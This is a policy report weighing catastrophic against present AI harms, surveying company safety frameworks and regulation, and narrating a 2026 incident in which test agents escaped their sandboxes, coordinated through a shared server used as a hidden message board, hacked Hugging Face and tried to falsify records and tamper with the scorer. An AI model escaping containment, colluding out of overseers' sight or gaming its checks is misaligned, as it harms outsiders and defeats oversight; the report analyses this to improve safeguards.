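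Lazar and colleagues also expected a "rogue human" using AI to cause serious harm long before a rogue AI did. They pointed out that the people warning of extinction were best placed to gain wealth and power from AI, and that some of the regulations they proposed would strengthen their position. Finally, they asked why anyone should trust institutions to control future AI if those institutions had not dealt with the AI of 2023.

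The harms of existing systems also fall on people who have little influence over the debate. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker says most people in the technology industry don't have to worry that a biased algorithm will deny them a job, a bank loan or parole. She and her co-authors also complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from the benefits of AI, such as helping radiologists identify high-risk patients.

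This is a strong case for acting on present harms, because regulators can find the people affected, try a remedy and see whether it works. It is a weaker reason to put off work on catastrophes than it was in 2023. The argument relied on the danger being distant, and researchers such as Jacob Coxon now think the danger could arrive by the end of the decade. Anyone who still wants governments to wait has to explain why such estimates are wrong, or why preparation can begin later.

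Lazar and colleagues called for institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones, and for practical steps against risks that had not yet materialised. They thought extreme risks should be part of the discussion but should not dominate it.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor later gave a fuller argument against building policy around catastrophe. They classify disaster from a misaligned AI as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk might really be zero and further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent, but the asteroid was either on a collision course or not, and more measurements could settle which. The risk of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on how events unfold, and nobody can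 settle it by observing the world more closely today.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe because organisations usually give a system more power only after it has worked well in less important jobs. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. They treat deception by AI models as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals.

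The 2026 incidents are evidence against part of this argument. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, which shows that a system that gets out of its test environment can harm outsiders before anyone has trusted it with an important job. But the attack fell far short of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could try to correct the problem afterwards, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing. It is more useful to filter suspicious emails, protect browsers and train recipients. These defences also work against phishing emails that humans write.

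Narayanan and Kapoor divide the measures for resilience into four groups. Three of them should help whether or not AI ever becomes hard to control:

- Protecting institutions such as a free press.
- Building the knowledge and expertise that good policy needs, for example by paying for research on AI risks.
- Preparing specific defences, including early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

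The fourth group of measures includes releasing open models and encouraging competition. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but cautiously recommend them for now. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because they think it would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would leave society depending on a few safeguards that might fail.

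Resilience still requires worst-case analysis. Officials can't build an early-warning system until someone works out what it should warn about, and a hospital can't prepare for an AI-assisted cyberattack without some idea of which machines would fail first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor confirm that their essay recommended resilience chiefly as a way to deal with potentially catastrophic risks. Their definition of a speculative risk is also a reason to study one, just as astronomers kept watching YR4. But they oppose restricting people's freedom on the basis of probabilities that nobody can justify.

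### Who has to prove what?

In reply to the *Nature* editorial, Price argues that the burden of proof is heavier for those who dismiss the danger of extinction, even if they are experts, because wrongly dismissing it would be the more serious mistake. He says *Nature* could not have had the expertise to meet that burden, with researchers as eminent as Stuart Russell on the other side.

His argument works against people who want nobody to study the danger, but it doesn't show how a government should divide its time between the risk of extinction and biased lending. *Nature* could accept that a few people should study extinction and still object that ministers talk about little else.

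Price prefers not to divide the work. He quotes Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who observed in 2019 that decisions about technology today can limit people's choices later. He also credits Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher with points similar to his own about the drawbacks of separating short-term and long-term risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the internet as an example of how early design choices can shape a technology for a long time. If companies now get used to AI agents that keep no record of what they do, nobody will be able to check whether an agent has treated job applicants unfairly. The lack of records would also make it harder to investigate a much more dangerous agent later.

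Groups that share records can still specialise. Just Security's *Weighing the Risks* argues that different groups can work on different risks at the same time. Governments can use existing tools against bias and the exploitation of workers, while AI researchers are better placed to work on keeping powerful systems under control, and the two kinds of work rarely need the same people.

### Waiting for evidence

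Governments that put present harms first often ask for evidence of a danger before acting on it. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that AI risk management should be "rooted in science and fact". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

That September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal" government policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They thought major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

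Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because the records could later appear in court. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no evidence. Casper and colleagues compare this with the Challenger disaster, which followed a run of successful NASA launches.

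They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. Five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 proposal had links to technology companies that its first version did not disclose. This is a good reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with an AI system, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. But if officials know too little about a risk, they have more reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information.

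Their list of 15 such measures includes risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, by their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five more. The United States had only one in place, a government institute to study AI.

Bommasani and many of the same colleagues made a similar argument in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, they wanted governments to help produce evidence and build scientific consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

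This distinction also bears on whether worst-case findings should be binding. A law that requires developers to do worst-case analysis is process regulation, and the weakness of the evidence is a reason to pass it. A law that lets an official block a release is substantive regulation, so it needs stronger evidence or at least a separate defence. California's 2025 law is mostly process regulation.

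Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the drawbacks of process rules, though. They want courts to be able to compare developers' safety documents, so that companies compete to be careful. But the threat of lawsuits gave American environmental agencies a reason to write documents to satisfy judges, and AI companies might do the same.

Much also depends on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts harm that has already happened, but also predictions, simulations, and tests in which people try to make a system fail. By that standard, AISI's simulated attacks are evidence even though no real company lost money. A written scenario alone is much weaker evidence, but it can still justify a simulation.

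### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of *Nature*'s complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short text, about AI threatening human existence. Others read headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines.

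Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, although not every experiment included all three ratings. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the difference from the control group.

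| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after headlines about extinction | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Capability, 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact, 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | No |

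The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would probably pass the usual 5 percent test by luck. The drop of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. From the published figures, that experiment's margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop of 0.42 points seems unlikely.

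People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the study that the claim of distraction is simply false. That goes too far, because the experiments measured public concern just after people had read a few headlines, not research budgets, laws or the effect of years of news coverage.

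The design also leaves out one of the main ways crowding out could happen. Reading about extinction added to whatever participants already knew about bias. But a newspaper has only one front page, so a story about extinction may replace one about bias before any reader sees it. A parliamentary committee with six days for hearings has to make similar choices. Hoes herself drew a narrower conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

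To test the claim about budgets, researchers would need to follow grants and job openings over several years. If money for work on extinction risk grew while money for work on bias fell, they would still have to show that the growth caused the fall. Some donors care only about extinction and would not have paid for research on bias anyway.

### Guns and ordinary bombs

AI companies may also neglect some dangers while preparing for worse ones. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026) that American AI companies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He cites their hiring, risk reports and grants, and finds much less work on conventional attacks, although terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives.

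Brobst thinks AI could make such attacks deadlier by giving attackers better information. The two bombs at the 2013 Boston Marathon killed three people, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. Police have already described a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

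A small increase in an existing harm can cause as many expected deaths as a rare catastrophe. If terrorists killed 7,000 people a year and AI made their attacks 10 percent deadlier, 700 more people would die each year. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a million people would cause the same number of expected deaths if its yearly chance were about one in 1,400. If such a pandemic is much more likely than that, or could kill far more people, the companies' priorities may be right. But they can't tell from the size of the worst case alone, and Brobst asks them to consider probability as well as magnitude.

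California's law has a similar gap. A bombing as deadly as Oklahoma City would easily pass its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. But if a person carried it out with an ordinary bomb and a model only helped plan it, the attack would not seem to fall under any of the three routes to harm that the law covers. A company could meet its duty to assess catastrophic risk without studying such an attack.

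Brobst's article is an opinion piece, and he doesn't show that work on pandemics caused the companies to neglect bombs, which they might have ignored anyway. The Government Accountability Office found that four leading chatbots produced viable plans for attacks, which supports his claim that the safeguards are weak, whatever the reason. He recommends hiring experts on terrorism and conventional weapons, working with police and intelligence agencies to find dangerous accounts, and stopping models from translating weapons manuals or designing replacement parts.

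### Where the aims compete

Worst-case analysis and the study of present systems compete most for people who could do either. If a company has four people who know how to test whether a model helps with weapons, it has to choose whether they test for help with pathogens or with truck bombs, or else hire more people. A researcher who can read a model's internals could look for the cause of biased answers or for signs of deception, but not both at once.

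Computing power is also limited, and a thorough search for a model's worst behaviour can use a lot of it. Interpretability research on the largest models needs computing power too, although Amodei says academics can do much of the basic research without much of it. Academics also need access to models, but a company gives up less by providing that access than by giving up its own chips.

The same work can often help people understand present systems and prepare for worst cases. A record of what an AI agent did can help prove discrimination or explain a cyberattack. Regulators can use incident reports to learn about current fraud, and scenario writers can later use the same reports as material. A hospital that improves its computer security is safer from both ordinary criminals and a future AI system. Companies and governments could start with measures like these while they argue about the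 rest.

Open-weight models are harder to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing them because more people can then study them, use them for defence and compete with the largest companies. But anyone who downloads such a model can also remove its safeguards, and more staff or money would not resolve this conflict between wide access and keeping safeguards in place.

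## Who does worst-case work in AI companies, and what power they have

The leading AI companies employ people to study how their models could cause a catastrophe, and most of the rules these people work under apply when a company is about to release a model. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The attack shows how these arrangements work when no one has to make a decision about a release.

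### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI founded its Preparedness team in October 2023, led by the machine-learning researcher Aleksander Madry. The team was separate from Superalignment, which the company dissolved the following year. OpenAI asked Preparedness to track, forecast and protect against four kinds of catastrophic risk: persuasion aimed at individuals; hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without human help.

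The team also asked the public for risks it had overlooked, offering $25,000 in OpenAI credits for each of the ten best ideas about how someone could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe. It received hundreds of entries. Winning entries included starting a financial crisis in an important country, crashing planes by interfering with radio frequencies, and tampering with patients' doses of medicine. About 70 percent of entrants emphasised that AI could make malicious people more persuasive.

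At $250,000 in credits, the contest was a cheap way to collect ideas from outsiders. But it covered only misuse by people, so it was unlikely to produce a scenario in which agents attack a company without being told to. The popularity of persuasion also suggests that a large crowd may mostly have the same idea.

OpenAI's Preparedness team tests models and writes reports, but other people make the decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from several parts of the company assesses the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's executives. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them and has had the authority to delay a release since 2024. The blogger thezvi reviewed the first version of the policy the team works under in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, and liked that it set separate thresholds for releasing a model and for continuing to train it.

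On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI sorts its models' abilities into tiers of danger for hacking, weapons and loss of control. If the remaining risk is too high after it has added safeguards, it will not deploy the model until it has added more. If the risk is acceptable, it writes down why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This last requirement is good because it helps staff know when to repeat the analysis.

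The second policy covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models that it uses only internally. It also describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory. OpenAI's rules were therefore least developed for the kind of failure that was already happening. Two days before it published them, some of its agents had broken out of their test environment and reached the internet.

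### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, compared the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three companies had set conditions for halting both development and deployment if their safeguards were not good enough.

In its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

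The change reduces the risk that a pause lets a less careful company get ahead, but the same alarming finding could then stop Anthropic's work when the company is far ahead and not when the race is close. Managers are also under the most pressure to cut corners in a close race, so the analysts would have the least power when the company most needed them.

The policy replaces the pledge with Risk Reports, which Anthropic's staff write every three to six months, and published plans for improving the company's safeguards. Each report covers how dangerous the company's models are, what protects against each danger and how much risk remains. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic has therefore made its worst-case analysis more regular while promising less about what it will do with the results.

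A company without a binding pledge can still choose to pause. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic said it decided on its six-week delay to pre-training independently of any safety incidents. If so, the delay is evidence that such a company may pause before something goes wrong, though nobody outside Anthropic could have relied on it to do so.

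Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company tests its strongest models regularly and sets alert thresholds below these levels, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan and send it to one or more internal councils for approval. Different people run the tests and approve the plan, which gives some independence, but they all work for Google.

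### Six weeks of warnings

In ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to know the most its models could do. It relied on isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, to keep the agents away from one another and from the internet.

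OpenAI had foreseen that agents might try to get out, but not how they would do it. The agents could download software from an internal server called Artifactory, and in May some began leaving notes there for other agents to find. "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" one wrote. Agents came to use the server as a message board, where they shared ways of reaching the internet through flaws in Artifactory.

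In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several occasions on which its staff or its security tools noticed something wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
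| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
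| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Over the next three days the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

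Hugging Face noticed an attack involving OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the police, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

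Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Not acting was the bigger failure, since people at OpenAI saw the message board in May and again in June. But those who restarted the tests in July did not understand what it meant. NASA had the same problem with Challenger, when the officials who approved the launch did not know what the engineers knew about the seals.

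### What nobody had asked

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board in July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had got the codes in the intended way. They tried to get past this check by replacing the target software, falsifying their records or interfering with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents gained nothing by hacking a company to get around it.

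A scenario writer would have been unlikely to predict that. Asking a much simpler question, what an agent does when its task is impossible, would have come closer. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An engineer who knew the test well could have raised the question in a premortem without any theory about rogue AI.

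OpenAI also knew that its models kept working at hard tasks for a long time. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In it, the company described giving some staff a model built for long tasks, seeing failures that its usual tests had missed, and pausing their access while it wrote new tests. So part of the company had already found that persistent models could misbehave in new ways.

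Outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of who noticed what inside the company. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the warnings in May, and left its own investigation and planned remedies out of their scope. OpenAI could also remove information that was not already public. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that, in some judgement calls, it considered whether other developers would invite investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

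OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is probably reliable as far as it goes, because it embarrasses the company. But OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue, or say whether anyone senior heard about it. Investigators could find out by asking those involved. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, with the right to interview staff, see complete records and run the models involved.

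### Who has to stop a run now

OpenAI's most important change since the attack is that staff are now expected to pause an activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the system pages the safety, security and research teams to make that decision. In June, an alert did not stop the run because the people who investigated it saw no need to stop it.

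Thiokol's engineers were in the opposite position, because they had to prove that the boosters would fail. Under the new rule, ignorance counts in favour of stopping. The rule also lets people on call at three in the morning order a stop without having to wake an executive and persuade her.

The alerts come from programs that read a model's reasoning and actions as it works. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. It estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

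OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that this system would have paged the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had similar monitors before the attack but did not run them on ExploitGym. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour after it knew what the agents had done, so the monitors might miss a new kind of attack. A day's warning would also have helped only if the people who received it had acted, and they did not act on a warning two weeks before the attack.

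Stopping everything also took longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Finding the last known version took ten days from the alert, even though all of them ran on the company's own computers. OpenAI says it is building tools to let responders halt tests across the company by type of task or agent.

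### The pauses

OpenAI paused work several times between July and November 2026. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models. According to InfoCom, TechCrunch connects that pause to several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. So agents were still getting past OpenAI's controls about two months after the Hugging Face attack.

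OpenAI also held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company says it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and admits that its new requirements slow its releases.

These pauses show that safety findings can stop work at OpenAI even when the company loses a lot by it, but most of them came after something had already gone wrong. The clearest exception came on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that an earlier Astra model might have reached "Critical", its highest level for hacking, and required extra monitoring before anyone had shown that the model had caused harm. OpenAI also gave preliminary evidence about that model as one of its reasons for slowing down in August. The company acted because it could not rule out the danger, which is how worst-case analysis should work.

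In a September policy statement, OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard. But OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and they have a strong reason not to stop for long because their competitors may continue. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow the race alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone.

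On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a common rule for AI developers. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would agree on a series of limits to how capable AI may become, and each developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing one. To cross the first limit, a developer would have to show that it can reliably monitor its model's behaviour.

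The proposal depends on everyone measuring capability the same way. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect how much a model improves when it reasons step by step. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's private code. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Until companies settle these points, a developer could exceed a limit and deny it, and no rival could prove otherwise.

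### Safety cases

A company that has to show its safeguards are good enough can use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and many other industries, including aerospace and car manufacturing, have since used them.

Suppose OpenAI had needed a safety case before it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The main claim would be that the agents could not harm anyone outside the company. To support it, staff would have to argue that Artifactory was secure and that the agents therefore could not reach the internet. They could show that they had blocked the flaw the agents used to become administrators in June. But agents had already found several ways to misuse the server, and nobody had evidence that they would not find another.

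A reviewer might still have let the tests go ahead, but she would have seen that the argument depended on one server and could have asked the staff to disconnect it first. The internal team that saw agents using the message board in May would also have had somewhere to send its evidence.

OpenAI began to adopt the idea, though more cautiously than a strict rule would require, when it published guidelines for reinforcement learning on September 29 (described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings surprises. The guidelines did not cover how a company uses or releases a model after training.

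Some of the practical steps were stricter than that phrase suggests. OpenAI recommended that developers keep records that agents can't alter, and set up alerts that automatically pause a run as well as call a person. It also recommended that they measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set thresholds at which that rate blocks the work.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to use by its staff, and again before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from the board committee. OpenAI does not say that anyone outside the company has to accept the safety cases.

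*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have used safety cases so far. Engineers in older industries start a safety case when they begin to design a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly tried to show that a finished model is safe to release because nobody can find anything wrong with it. Nobody would accept that argument for an aircraft engine, which is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it has never failed a test.

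OpenAI's plan to apply safety cases during training addresses part of this criticism. The other danger is that a company writes the case to justify a decision it has already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, who was also one of METR's investigators, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that gathering evidence about risks throughout development is what a good safety case is for. Both could be right, because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. A company could reduce this bias by paying a second team to attack the argument and by recording how often it rejects a case.

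### Rehearsing the aftermath

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately discussing what would happen after an AI catastrophe. According to NDTV, they were thinking particularly of a cyberattack that cut off electricity, water, banking or the internet. The scenarios included a swarm of agents escaping from a company's test environment. Several people in the industry told Axios that a major incident could happen within six to twelve months.

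Much of this planning was about politics. The companies did not expect new AI laws under present conditions, but they wanted to influence any laws that followed a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that the planning covered how to educate Congress afterwards, since lawmakers might try to slow or stop AI development.

A company could plan very well for the public reaction to the attack without making anyone safer. For example, rehearsing an executive's testimony to Congress doesn't shorten the time it takes to shut down an agent. The executive may even come away feeling better prepared for a disaster than her company is, much as organisations felt reassured after writing the plans that Clarke calls fantasy documents.

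Responding to the attack itself is a different task. RAND, an American research institute, ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend how the president should respond to a massive cyberattack that the government could not confidently trace. An AI company could run a similar exercise in which its staff have to find out whether the attacking agents are their own, which OpenAI did not determine until 20 July.

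An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. It is unclear from the statement whether the exercises concern politics, emergency response or prevention. Outsiders could tell more from what the company changed afterwards. Disconnecting a server or letting more people stop a run would show that an exercise was worst-case analysis in the sense relevant here, and not public relations that produced only a press statement and a list of senators to contact.

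### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a standing practice. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, so they must develop scenarios for each serious risk, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if the risk stays within that level. They must also make particular people responsible for managing, monitoring and checking the risk, and give them enough money, staff and computing power.

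The Code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting employees challenge decisions about risk and by not rewarding them for taking excessive risks. This could bring engineers into worst-case work, which most other rules do not attempt. But it is the hardest part to enforce, because a regulator can check that a document names a risk's owner much more easily than it can find out whether an engineer thinks an objection would damage her career.

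California's SB 53 reaches further inside companies in one respect, by requiring large developers to report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and one that puts lives in imminent danger to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" under the law.

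The Hugging Face attack may not count as a critical safety incident under California law. Most of the definition requires injury, death or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify their records, but the law exempts tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test qualifies. A company could therefore have a case for not reporting even a warning as clear as this one to the state.

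SB 53 mainly leads most companies to produce documents. The law requires a large developer to follow only its own published framework, so Anthropic was free to drop its pledge to pause.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor could make it harder for a company to claim a practice it doesn't follow, for instance by counting how many serious alerts led to a pause within 30 minutes. But companies now release several models a year, so they may release many more before the first audit.

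The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has similar provisions but no legal force. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had a board committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Without a rule about what the committee must see and when it must act, a company can meet that part of the accord without changing anything.

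None of these rules lets an official stop a particular training run because of a worst-case finding. OpenAI has asked for a federal law that would keep it that way. Thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* says the company wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not to approve or block their release. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, supports this because he doesn't want testing to turn into licensing. Dario Amodei's November plan would create the kind of licensing Ball wants to avoid, since it would let the government block training or release.
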